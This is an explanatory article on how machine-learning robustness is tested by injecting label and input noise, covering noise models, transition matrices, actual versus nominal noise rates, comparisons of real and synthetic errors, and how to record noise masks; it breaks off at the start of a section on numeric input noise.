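# Testing learning algorithms with injected label noise and corrupted data: contamination protocols, random splits and the spread of results

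## What a contamination experiment is and what it can test

A contamination experiment measures how well a machine-learning method copes with bad data. The experimenter takes a data set that seems mostly correct, damages a chosen share of it on purpose, trains a model on the damaged copy and scores the model on examples that escaped the damage. Doing this again with more damage, and again with different random choices, produces the usual exhibit: a table of mean scores, each with a plus-or-minus figure beside it. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "contamination" often means that test questions have leaked into the training data. Here it always means the deliberate damage.)

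### The basic design

Take a table of 1,000 past loans. Each row gives some facts about one borrower, such as income and the size of the loan, and a last column records whether the borrower repaid. 600 did and 400 did not. The facts are the inputs and the last column is the label. A *learner* is a training procedure that turns such a table into a model, here one that predicts repayment for a new borrower. The experiment then runs as follows:

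1. Shuffle the rows and divide them into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, keeping the 60:40 mix in each part. The training rows fit the model, the validation rows serve for choosing its settings, and the test rows serve for scoring the finished model. One such division is a *split*.
2. Pick 120 of the 600 training rows at random and reverse their labels. This is *label noise* at a rate of 20%.
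3. Train the learner on all 600 rows, with nothing to mark the damaged ones.
4. Count how often the model is right on the 200 test rows, whose labels nobody has touched.
5. Go back to step 2 with other rates, including 0%.

Suppose two learners go through this and get the following (illustrative) percentages of test rows right:

| Share of training labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
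| Learner A | 90 | 88 | 84 | 77 | 63 |
| Learner B | 84 | 83 | 82 | 79 | 70 |
| Always predicting "repaid" | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Plotting a learner's row against the noise rate gives its *degradation curve*. The bottom row is the *majority-class baseline*, the accuracy of always predicting the most common class.

The test labels stay clean because errors in them can lower a model's score without the model being any worse. If the experimenter reversed a fifth of the test labels too, a model that is right about 90% of loans would agree with only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them, a drop of 16 points. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) adds noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40% to the training labels only, uses the clean training labels as the 0% reference, and keeps the same unmodified test set throughout.

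The *noise rate* is the share of labels that are wrong after step 2. It can be lower than the *nominal rate*, the share the experimenter asked for, because some recipes draw the new label from all the classes, including the correct one. The *noise mask* is the particular set of 120 rows and the values they received. A *seed* is a number that fixes one random choice. The loan experiment has one seed for the split and one for the mask, and a third if the learner is a neural network that starts from random weights. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), each combination of data set, noise type, rate and seed has one fixed file of noisy labels, and every competing method trains on that file.

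"Learner" has to cover the whole procedure, including the choice of settings and any step that selects data. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, added 10% label noise to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy was 81.8% after training on a random quarter of the images, but 27.5% after training on the quarter ranked highest by a common difficulty score, because mislabelled images look difficult and so rank highly.

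### Damage to labels, inputs and numerical outputs

The experimenter could instead keep the loan labels unchanged and damage the inputs, for example by adding random amounts to the income column. With images, this means adding blur or speckle. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varies the share of degraded images in the training set and scores the networks on clean and degraded test images, with ten runs at each level. It does this partly to test whether training on degraded images helps the network handle them later.

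If the last column held a sum of money recovered instead of a yes or no, the experimenter could not switch a label to the opposite class. They would have to choose the size of the errors as well as the share of rows to corrupt. With one row in five corrupted, errors of a dollar make a very different test from errors of a factor of a hundred.

The effect of 5% noise depends on which part of the data it is applied to. Quinlan showed this in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) with 551 chess positions, each described by 39 two-valued attributes. His decision trees had an error rate of 1.3% with 5% noise in the single most sensitive attribute, 2.6% with 5% noise in the class labels, and 11.9% with 5% noise in all the attributes at once. He added noise by replacing values with random ones, which for a two-valued attribute leaves the value unchanged half the time. Even so, 5% noise in every attribute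 produces an average of about one wrong value per position, and about 63% of positions have at least one. This accumulation of errors may also explain why later authors disagree about which kind of noise is worse. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, took from Quinlan's study that classification errors generally matter more than attribute noise. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, a benchmark for tools that find wrong labels, cite other work for the view that noise in the inputs is much more harmful. Quinlan's own figures fit either view, depending on whether one compares label noise with noise in a single attribute or in all of them.

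### Why inject errors at all

Real data sets contain plenty of errors, but nobody knows which rows they are in, and the number of errors cannot be varied. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* that the noise level in large image collections gathered from the web is "fixed and unknown", so these collections cannot be used to test how a method behaves as the noise grows. To get real errors in controlled amounts, Jiang and colleagues had to pay for about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images, whereas reversing 120 labels in a table costs nothing.

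Injection also leaves an exact record of which labels were changed. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), each telescope image has a fixed label recording its true origin and a training label that the experimenters may falsify. Comparing the two gives the noise mask. The experimenter can also change the noise rate while holding the split, the learner and the kind of error constant, which no natural data set allows.

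The record covers only the injected errors, not those already in the data. Goswami and colleagues cite an estimate that ten widely used benchmark data sets contain at least 3.3% wrong labels on average, so the results in the "0%" column of a robustness table usually come from data with a small share of wrong labels.

### Where the design comes from

Statisticians studied contamination in numerical data before others studied it in class labels. Huber (2002) recounts in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that Tukey pointed out in 1960 that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to seemingly negligible deviations from their assumptions. Huber's own contamination model from the 1960s makes this idea precise by supposing that a share 1 − ε of the observations comes from the assumed distribution and a share ε comes from another, unknown one. In 1970–71, a group at Princeton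 simulated some 68 ways of estimating the centre of a distribution under some 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size. The random variability of the simulations easily exceeded the differences between estimators that the group wanted to measure, a problem that persists today.

Learning theory supplied the coin toss. In Angluin and Laird's model the learner receives examples whose labels were correct until a biased coin, tossed separately for each example, reversed some of them with probability η below one half. Consider a rule that is wrong about a share *d* of all cases. It disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

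*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η),

while the perfect rule disagrees at rate η. The perfect rule therefore still wins on average, but by a margin that shrinks to nothing as η approaches one half. On the 600 training loans, a rule with 10% error has on average 60 more disagreements than the perfect rule when the labels are clean, 36 more at 20% noise and 12 more at 40%. A lead of 12 is thin enough for luck to matter: at 40% noise the worse rule ties with or beats the perfect one about 7% of the time, and a learner has a great many such rules to choose from.

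Angluin and Laird contrast this with an earlier model by Leslie Valiant, in which an adversary picks the corrupted examples and their labels. For a wide range of problems, no learner can reach 10% error if the adversary corrupts 10% or more of the examples. With enough data, a learner can tolerate any noise rate below 50% when coin tosses decide which labels are wrong. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, called the coin-toss model "a common paradigm for experimental machine learning research".

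The deep-learning version starts with Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label with probability *p*, and raised *p* from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly at every level, while the test error climbed steadily to 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, reported more than 90% test accuracy on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one, although many readers had concluded from the 2016 paper that neural networks are fragile under label noise.

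These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues *replaced* labels in a set of fixed size, so each increase in noise also removed correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues kept the clean examples and *added* noisy ones. With 100 noisy examples for each clean one, and random labels spread evenly over the ten digits, the right label still appears 11 times in 101 and each wrong one about 10 times. A model can learn from that small excess if it has enough data. Rolnick and colleagues say that training with this much noise needs a significantly larger data set.

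### Four claims from one table

People use tables like the one of scores for learners A and B to support at least four different statements, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim a contamination experiment can test is one like "Learner A is accurate at 20% noise". Supporting it requires clean test labels, the actual noise rate, a baseline for comparison, and enough repetitions to show that 84% accuracy was not a lucky draw. The baseline matters because at 40% noise learner A scores 63%, only three points (six test rows) above always predicting "repaid", whereas 63% on CIFAR-10 would be far above guessing. The noise rate also has to be one that people care about. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) uses 5, 10, 20 and 40%, a fairly typical range. Goswami and colleagues regard noise in more than half the labels as unrealistic,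 though some studies go up to 80%.

Saying that learner B loses little to noise means comparing its scores with and without noise, so the 0% score must come from the same splits and the same procedure for choosing settings. A small loss alone doesn't make a learner the better choice. B drops two points between 0% and 20% noise and A drops six, but A is still more accurate at 20%. A rule that always predicts "repaid" loses nothing. Scores can even rise with noise. On a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, Goswami and colleagues' classifiers had a weighted F1 (a measure out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 73.6 without injected noise, 77.7 with noise that depended on the true class, and 68.5 with noise that depended on the individual tweet. Goswami and colleagues suggest that noise sometimes keeps a model from overfitting. That may be so, but anyone who sees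 such a gain should first check how much the score varies from run to run.

In the table, learner A beats learner B up to 20% noise but not from 30% on, so a claim that A is better has to state the noise range. At 20% the lead is two points, or four test rows. To trust that lead, one would want both learners run on the same splits and the same noise masks, with the difference computed for each run, because the plus-or-minus figures beside two separate means are not enough to show whether the lead is real. Both learners also need the same effort spent on their settings, since a poorly tuned rival is easy to beat. Jiang and colleagues found that, for a single method, a careful search over settings could make the difference between good and bad performance.

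A bank most needs to know whether these learners will cope with the errors in its own records, and nothing in the table directly shows that they will. Clerks misrecord awkward cases, such as a loan repaid two years late, rather than cases chosen at random. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) describes symmetric noise, in which every wrong class is equally likely, as an improbable model of real errors but also the main baseline in the field. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) similarly reports that random flipping gives precise control over the noise rate but does not reproduce the way annotators make mistakes. Some experimenters try to make the noise more realistic. The chest radiograph study reversed positive findings at the stated rate and negative ones at a quarter of it, to imitate the weak labels common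 in that field. This is better than reversing both at the same rate, but it is still a guess about the real errors.

The best evidence on how far results carry over comes from Jiang and colleagues, who built two matching versions of their data sets, each with ten noise levels from 0 to 80%. They flipped labels symmetrically in one version and replaced correctly labelled images with wrongly labelled ones from the web in the other. On photographs of 196 car models, ordinary networks trained from scratch averaged 53.8% accuracy across the noise levels with flips and 77.7% with web errors, so the synthetic test was far too pessimistic. The ranking of methods also changed. With networks already trained on other images, the method MentorNet beat Mixup by 75.9% to 73.1% under flips but lost by 82.6% to 85.0% under web errors. Real errors may not always be milder than synthetic ones, however. In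 *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten noise-handling methods on seven medical data sets and found that performance fell substantially under both real-world noise and high synthetic noise.

The bank needs a sample of its own records with verified labels. It could check 200 loans against the payment histories, train a model on the remaining records as the clerks left them, and score it on the checked ones. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 medical papers and recommends this kind of ground truth over injected noise whenever it is available. Such a test gives one point rather than a curve, because it covers only the noise rate already in the records. The inputs of the checked loans should stay as messy as they will be in use. Quinlan found that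 when the objects to classify had heavily corrupted attributes, a correct decision tree grown from clean data did worse than an imperfect one grown from data with similar corruption.

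## Flipping labels: noise models and the rate actually injected

A *noise model* is the rule for choosing which rows get a wrong label and which wrong label each one gets. The second choice arises only with more than two classes, because with two classes each row has just one possible wrong label, while with ten it has nine. Papers often shorten the noise model to a phrase like "40% symmetric noise", but two experiments that fit this phrase can differ in how many labels are wrong. Even when two noise models produce the same number of wrong labels, the resulting data can differ greatly in how hard it is to learn from.

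### Transition matrices

When the chance of an error depends only on the true class, a table called the *transition matrix* describes the noise model completely. Its entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an example of true class *i* receives label *j*. Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal entry T<sub>ii</sub> is the chance that the label stays correct. To inject the noise, the experimenter draws a new label for each training example, using the probabilities in the row for its true class.

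Here is the matrix row for photographs of cats in a data set with four classes, under three noise models that each make 40% of the labels wrong:

| Noise model | "cat" | "dog" | "horse" | "truck" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Pair-flip | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of each | 60% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

For *symmetric noise* with rate η and K classes, the diagonal entries are 1 − η and all the others are η/(K − 1). *Pair-flip noise* assigns all of η to one wrong class, usually the next in the list, with the last class wrapping round to the first. That order is often arbitrary. On CIFAR-10, for example, the rule relabels cats as deer. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (Shin, Ha and colleagues, 2020) also uses mixtures like the one in the bottom row to represent errors that come mainly from one similar class, plus some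 random errors.

Other noise models use more plausible confusions. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) uses product titles from the online marketplace Allegro. One of its noise models flips labels only between neighbouring categories in the shop's catalogue, such as from summer tyres to winter tyres. Another takes its transition matrix from the mistakes of an ordinary classifier. Shin and colleagues did the same for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but their network classified only 53% of the validation images correctly, so it probably made some mistakes that no person would.

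The overall noise rate is the average of 1 − T<sub>ii</sub> over the classes, weighted by how common each class is. Papers often give a per-class rate instead. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, test "asymmetric" noise at 20, 30 and 40% using a recipe from Giorgio Patrini and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, this recipe turns trucks into cars, birds into aeroplanes and deer into horses, and swaps cats with dogs. The other five classes stay clean, so at a nominal 40%, only 20% of all labels are wrong. The gap can be larger when some classes are more common than others. The chest radiograph study reverses positive findings at the stated rate and negative findings at a quarter of it, so if one image in ten is positive, a stated 40% gives an overall rate of 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13%.

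### How much noise leaves the true class ahead

A learner that sees only noisy labels can, even with unlimited data, do no better than find the most frequent label for each kind of input. More data stops helping once a wrong label becomes more frequent than the right one. For examples of class *i*, the true label stays ahead as long as T<sub>ii</sub> is larger than every other entry in its row. Under symmetric noise this means 1 − η > η/(K − 1), or

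η < (K − 1)/K,

which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Under pair-flip noise the limit is 50% however many classes there are, because a single wrong label collects all the errors.

The true label's lead over its most common rival is a better guide to difficulty than the noise rate. At 40% noise on ten classes, symmetric noise leaves the true label with 60% against 4.4% for each rival, while pair-flip noise leaves it with 60% against 40% for a single rival. Symmetric noise would have to reach 72% to reduce the lead to the same 20 points (28% against 8%). Shin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. They held total noise at 40% and varied the mix of symmetric and asymmetric noise. An ordinary network scored 45.3% when all the noise was asymmetric, 49.9% when a quarter of it was symmetric and 53.0% when half was.

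Even when most labels in each class remain correct, noise can still mislead a learner if the inputs leave the true class uncertain, as they do with loans. Suppose clerks record 40% of repaid loans as defaults and 10% of defaults as repaid. A borrower with a 70% chance of repaying will be recorded as "repaid" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%, so a learner with unlimited data will predict a default. Under this noise, it predicts "repaid" only for borrowers whose true chance of repaying is above 80%. If the two error rates are equal and below 50%, the cut-off stays at 50%.

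Symmetric noise shrinks the differences between class probabilities without changing their order. Lemire Paquin and colleagues build on a known result about loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors during training. If the loss summed over all possible labels is the same for every prediction, the model with the lowest average loss under symmetric noise also has the lowest average loss on clean data. This holds for any noise rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The guarantee applies to averages over unlimited data, and other kinds of noise need further assumptions.

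### Two definitions of symmetric noise

Shin and colleagues set out two recipes that both go by the name of symmetric noise. Each picks examples with probability *p*. The *exclusive* version gives them a label drawn from the K − 1 wrong classes. The *inclusive* version draws from all K classes, so one redrawn label in K comes out correct by luck. The actual noise rate is then

*p* − *p*/K = *p*(K − 1)/K.

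A nominal 50% becomes 45% with ten classes and 25% with two:

| Nominal rate, inclusive version | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual rate, 2 classes | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Actual rate, 10 classes | 18% | 36% | 45% | 72% | 90% |
| Actual rate, 100 classes | 19.8% | 39.6% | 49.5% | 79.2% | 99% |

With two classes, the choice of recipe can decide the result. In the loan example, learner A scores 63% when 40% of the labels are wrong and 84% when 20% are. The inclusive recipe set to 40% makes only 20% of the labels wrong, so an experimenter who uses it will report 84% as the accuracy "at 40% noise". The same halving applies to any two-way label, including the choice between two answers in preference data for language models.

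Published experiments use both versions. The 2016 experiments that gave CIFAR-10 images random labels used the inclusive one. Jiang and colleagues excluded the true label so that *p* would be the exact noise level whatever the number of classes. Lemire Paquin and colleagues start from the inclusive *p* and convert it to η. One advantage of the inclusive *p* is that the true label's probability exceeds each wrong label's by exactly 1 − *p* for any number of classes.

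With ten or more classes and moderate noise, the difference is small. Shin and colleagues ran their own training method on both versions at a nominal 40% noise and got 94.1% (inclusive) and 94.0% (exclusive) on CIFAR-10, and 74.2% and 74.0% on CIFAR-100. The choice could matter more at 80%, where the exclusive version leaves 20% of CIFAR-10 labels correct against 8.9% for each wrong class, while the inclusive one leaves 28% against 8%. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 51.9% at 60% symmetric noise to 32.6% at 80%, almost a point of accuracy per point of noise. A hidden eight-point difference in the noise rate could therefore outweigh the gap between two competing methods. The best two losses in that study were less than a point apart at 80%.

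When code redraws labels over all K classes, an actual noise rate of η requires *p* = ηK/(K − 1). For 20% noise on the loans, that means redrawing 40% of the labels.

### Exact counts and independent flips

The experimenter can also choose between flipping an exact number of labels and flipping each label independently with a fixed probability. With 200 training rows and a 10% rate, the exact method always flips 20 labels. Independent flips average 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2. About one run in twenty will have fewer than 12 flips or more than 28, so a run with a nominal rate of 10% may have an actual rate of 6% or 14%.

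When each of n labels is flipped independently with probability η, the standard deviation of the actual rate is √(η(1 − η)/n). That is 2.1 percentage points for these 200 rows, 1.6 for the 600 training loans at 20%, and 0.2 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at 40%. Jiang and colleagues call independent flipping equivalent to sampling a fixed share of each class when the classes are balanced. The two are equivalent on average, and the difference hardly matters in a data set as large as theirs. On a small table, the variation in the actual rate adds to the spread between runs.

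Fixing the total number of flips still leaves the number in each class to chance. If the experimenter reverses exactly 120 of the 600 loans at random, the number of reversed defaults averages 48, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Chance matters most for rare classes. With independent flips at 10%, a class with ten training rows has no flipped labels in 35% of runs. Under the inclusive recipe, the total number of wrong labels also varies, even when the number of redrawn rows is fixed. Redrawing 100 two-class labels makes 50 of them wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

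For small tables, it is usually better to flip an exact number of labels in each class, which keeps the actual noise rate close to the rate plotted on the degradation curve. Independent flips make sense when the number of errors would vary in practice, or when the experiment is meant to follow the coin-toss model of learning theory. Each run with independent flips should report its actual noise rate as well as the nominal one.

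### Which rates to test

Measured or estimated error rates in existing data sets give some idea of which noise rates are realistic. Rączkowska and colleagues list 8% for a set of easily confused animal photographs, about 20% for the web image collection WebVision, about 38% for the shop photographs of Clothing1M, and 33% and 50% for small text collections in Yorùbá and Hausa. Their own set of product titles has 15%. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) cites estimates of up to 30% for large healthcare data sets. None of these rates is close to 80%, so 80% is hard to defend as realistic. Researchers still test it; Lemire Paquin and colleagues, for example, use symmetric rates of 40, 60 and 80%.

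The argument for extreme rates is that they reveal failures that moderate rates hide. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared their own loss, α-MAE, with the older symmetric cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. At 40% symmetric noise, α-MAE scored 88.2% and symmetric cross-entropy 87.9%. At 80%, they scored 62.1% and 22.4%. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) argue similarly for hard kinds of noise, because people who use these methods in medicine or computer security need to know where they fail. With ten classes, 80% noise is also less extreme than it sounds, because the true label keeps a lead of 11 percentage points over each wrong one, compared with 20 points for 40% noise on two classes.

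Still, a user with 10% noise learns very little from a collapse at 80%. On clean CIFAR-10, ordinary training had slightly higher accuracy than α-MAE (93.5% against 92.6%), but at 40% symmetric noise its accuracy was far lower (69.7% against 88.2%). The order changes somewhere between those rates, and a table that jumps from 0 to 40% can't show where. Most users would learn more from results at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%, plus one much higher rate that the paper labels a stress test. With two classes, going past 40% is of little use, because correct labels then outnumber wrong ones by so little that the result depends mostly on the number of rows.

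When a class is rare, even a low overall flip rate can make most of the labels for that class wrong. If 5% of cases are positive and the experimenter flips 10% of all labels at random, 9.5% of the rows become false positives and only 4.5% remain true positives, so about two-thirds of the positive labels are wrong.

### Noise that depends on the example

People mislabel some examples more often than others of the same class. To imitate this, an experimenter has to give each example its own error probabilities. There are several ways to set these probabilities, and they differ mainly in what makes an example hard.

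The simplest for tabular data is a written rule. Jackson and colleagues flip a label with probability *p* only where a column has a certain value, or where two conditions hold together, or where at least one of two holds. They also let the probability change with the age of a record:

*P*(*t*) = *P*<sub>min</sub> + (*P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>) × |*t* − *t*<sub>ref</sub>| / (*t*<sub>max</sub> − *t*<sub>min</sub>).

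If the error rate rises linearly with a loan's age, from 5% for loans entered today to 30% for those entered ten years ago, it is 17.5% for a five-year-old loan. Rules like these are easy to state and repeat, but someone has to know or guess which rows the clerks got wrong.

For images, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* describes two earlier approaches. Xia and colleagues compute a separate flip probability for each image from a transformation of its features. Gu and colleagues train a pool of imperfect classifiers and let them act as annotators, with worse classifiers giving more noise. The benchmark's own method, CILN (for Corruption-Induced Label Noise), keeps the annotators good and makes their job harder. It works as follows for CIFAR-10:

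1. Damage every image in one of 15 ways, such as fog, blur or low contrast, at one of three strengths.
2. Show the damaged image to four trained networks of different designs, and record the probabilities that each gives to the ten classes.
3. Pick one of the four networks at random for each image and use its answer as the training label.
4. Train the learner under test on the original images with these labels, or on the damaged images if the experiment is meant to include bad inputs as well.

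With similar procedures for handwritten digits and census records, this gives 90 settings. The experimenter can't choose the noise rate, only measure it afterwards. It runs from 8.3% to 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 26.3% on the census data. To check that the noise depends on the example, the benchmark averages the squared distance between each example's label probabilities and the mean for its class. This average is zero if the noise depends only on the class. It was positive in all 45 CIFAR-10 settings, but often levelled off or fell at the highest strength, because badly damaged images all get similar answers.

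Zhang and colleagues' BadLabel goes further by choosing label errors designed to do the most damage. It trains a network for 120 passes over the clean data and keeps a running score for every pair of image and class, which drops whenever the network gives that class a low probability for that image. It then takes the images with the lowest scores, exactly as many as the noise rate requires, and gives each one its least plausible label. Ordinary instance-dependent noise collects near the boundaries between classes, but BadLabel's errors form clusters far from them, which a network can learn as if they were real patterns. Careless annotators don't make errors like these, and an attacker would need the correct labels to produce them, so the test is best read as a worst case.

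The limits from the transition matrix don't apply to any of these models. The result depends on whether the true label is the most common one among similar examples, which the overall noise rate doesn't measure. If 10% of all loan labels are wrong and the mislabeled loans are exactly those repaid late, a learner will get every late loan wrong, however much data it has.

### Same rate, different results

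Rączkowska and colleagues compared real and synthetic errors at the same rate. They had 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories. According to customers' complaints and the company's own experts, 15% of the titles were in the wrong category. For the comparison, they injected 15% synthetic noise into the corrected labels. The same text classifier, trained in the ordinary way, had a test accuracy of 74.9% with clean labels, 72.0% with symmetric noise, 71.9% with pair-flips, 71.8% with flips between neighbouring categories, 70.8% with flips copied from a classifier's mistakes, and 63.7% with the real errors. The real errors therefore lowered accuracy about four times as much as symmetric noise. The remedies for label noise also stopped working on the real errors. Early-learning regularisation, for example, gained about 1.3 points on each of the three class-dependent kinds of synthetic noise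 but only 0.01 on the real errors.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on car photographs, by contrast, real errors from the web did much less damage than symmetric flips. This is probably because many of the mislabelled web images show something outside the label set, so they don't systematically train the network to confuse one car with another. Errors in a shop's catalogue do train such confusions, because sellers repeatedly put products in the same wrong category. On Jiang and colleagues' other data set, of everyday objects, the gap between flips and web errors depended on whether the network was pretrained. Networks trained from scratch averaged 58.3% accuracy under flips and 64.9% under web errors, but networks already trained on other images had nearly equal averages of 82.3% and 81.6%. Their robust training method, MentorMix, gained 16.3 points over ordinary training at 50% symmetric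 noise and 2.4 points at 50% web noise.

CIFAR-10N, the CIFAR-10 training set relabelled by three human annotators per image, allows injected noise to be compared with human errors on standard images. The majority vote is wrong for about 9% of images and a single annotator for about 18%. A third version, "Worst", uses a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one, and its error rate is 40%. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested six robust losses on CIFAR-10N. All six scored between 6 and 9 points lower on "Worst" than under 40% symmetric noise. With α-MAE, for example, accuracy was 88.2% under symmetric noise and 81.3% under the human errors. The 40% rate is somewhat artificial because it pools three people's mistakes, but the mistakes themselves are human. At a single annotator's error rate, α-MAE still reached about 89.5%.

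The broadest evidence for tabular data comes from Jackson and colleagues, who trained 22 kinds of model on 15 two-class tables. They compared random flips with what they call biased noise, which affects 30% of one subgroup, such as people in poverty, and flips labels mainly in one direction. By their figures, this makes about 7% of all labels wrong. ResNet, a neural network, had an average AUC of 81.0 on clean data. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones; 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.) Random noise of 10–20% lowered it to 80.0, and 30–40% lowered it to 76.9. Biased noise at about 7% lowered it by 4.4%, roughly as much as random noise at five times the rate. The type of noise also changed how the models ranked. Methods that combine many decision trees were the most consistently robust under random noise. Under biased noise, a transformer (a type of neural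 network) reached a higher AUC than the most robust of those methods on 10 of 13 tables, though it needed careful tuning.

Biased noise differs from random noise both in targeting a subgroup and in flipping labels mostly one way, which shifts the class balance wherever the flips fall. A run with one-way flips spread over all rows would show which difference does the harm. The 7% is also a nominal rate, equal to the subgroup's share of the table times 30%. In the table on deaths in intensive care, this gives 9.1%, but only about 8% of those patients died, and the flips mostly turn deaths into survivals. If the procedure reverses 30% of the deaths in the subgroup and nothing else, it changes at most 2.5% of the labels. The damage per wrong label would then be larger, which doesn't weaken the main finding but makes the rates hard to compare.

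Jackson and colleagues also found harm that was not visible in accuracy. On an unemployment dataset, accuracy stayed near 97% under biased noise, while for one neural network the gap in precision between racial groups grew by 700%. Accuracy had little room to change because only about 3.5% of the people in the dataset are positive cases, so always predicting the negative class would score about 96.5%.

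Methods built to resist label noise may depend on the kind of noise even more than ordinary training does. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which passes on to the other the examples that it finds easy to fit. DivideMix sorts the examples into an easy and a hard group and ignores the labels of the hard ones. Both assume that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong in each case:

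| Accuracy (%) at 40% noise | Symmetric | Instance-dependent | BadLabel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 79.9 | 78.9 | 58.8 |
| Co-Teaching | 84.8 | 73.4 | 56.8 |
| DivideMix | 95.1 | 85.8 | 58.4 |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8 | 89.7 | 86.7 |

DivideMix's advantage over ordinary training is 15 points under symmetric noise, 7 under instance-dependent noise and zero under BadLabel. Zhang and colleagues designed Robust DivideMix with BadLabel in mind, so its success there is less surprising than it looks. All the figures are the best test accuracy at any point in training, which overstates the performance of every method in the table. At 80% BadLabel noise, DivideMix learned the wrong labels as the right ones and scored 6.9%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

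The CILN experiments found a similar failure without an attacker. They compared CILN's noise with Gu and colleagues' imperfect annotators at close to the same rate, with all the networks below trained on undamaged images:

| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 | Imperfect annotators, 47.8% wrong | Low contrast, 47.3% wrong | Speckled images, 49.2% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 63.3 | 59.1 | 60.6 |
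| Co-Teaching | 65.8 | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| DivideMix | 57.8 | 45.2 | 45.8 |

At noise rates around 10 and 20%, the two sources of noise gave similar results. To explain the results at high rates, the CILN paper suggests that damaged images bias the annotating networks towards one class. Speckled images tend to look like frogs, so the share of "frog" labels rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. When so many wrong labels name the same class, they are as easy to fit as correct ones, so Co-Teaching keeps them.

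The Co-Teaching result is convincing, but it covers only one data set and three seeds. The DivideMix figures deserve less weight. In the same experiments, DivideMix reached only 69.2% with 11% noise, while ordinary training reached 84.4%. Zhang and colleagues got 92.0% from DivideMix with 20% instance-dependent noise, so something in the set-up other than CILN's noise probably lowered its performance.

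A study that uses only symmetric noise therefore risks picking the wrong method. Symmetric noise is still worth including because it allows comparison with earlier work, but the study also needs at least one noise model with concentrated errors. For the bank's loans, that could be one-way flips among the late payers.

### Recording the mask

Somebody who wants to repeat a run needs the same wrong labels on the same rows. The safest record is the mask itself. For each run, the experimenter should save:

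- the original and the noisy label of every training row, with an identifier that survives re-sorting;
- the transition matrix or rule, whether a redrawn label could be the true one, and whether the number of flips was exact (overall or per class) or left to chance;
- the actual noise rate, overall and per class, counted from the saved labels;
- the seed, the random-number generator and its software version, the order of the rows, and whether the split came before the noise.

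A seed alone is not enough to reproduce the flipped labels. The same seed gives a different mask if the rows are reordered, a new software version draws random numbers differently, or added code uses a random number before the flipping starts. Instance-dependent noise requires saving more information. CILN stores the clean and damaged versions of each image, the true label, the type and strength of the damage, and every annotating network's probabilities. These still don't determine the training labels, because a random draw selects which network's label is used, so the final labels must be saved too. BadLabel's mask depends on a whole training run, which may give different results on different hardware.

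Using the same random numbers to build the masks for different noise rates also helps. The experimenter assigns each row one number between 0 and 1 and one replacement label, and uses both at every rate. At 10% noise, the 10% of rows with the lowest numbers get their replacement labels, and at 20% noise, the lowest 20% do. Every row that is wrong at 10% therefore has the same wrong label at 20%, so a drop between two points on the degradation curve comes from the added errors rather than from redrawing the earlier ones.

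## Adding noise to inputs and outputs

When the corrupted data are numeric, the effect of the errors depends on their size and position as well as the share of values affected. An error that does little harm in the output a model is trained to predict can do great harm in one of its inputs.

### Choosing the columns, the rows and the size

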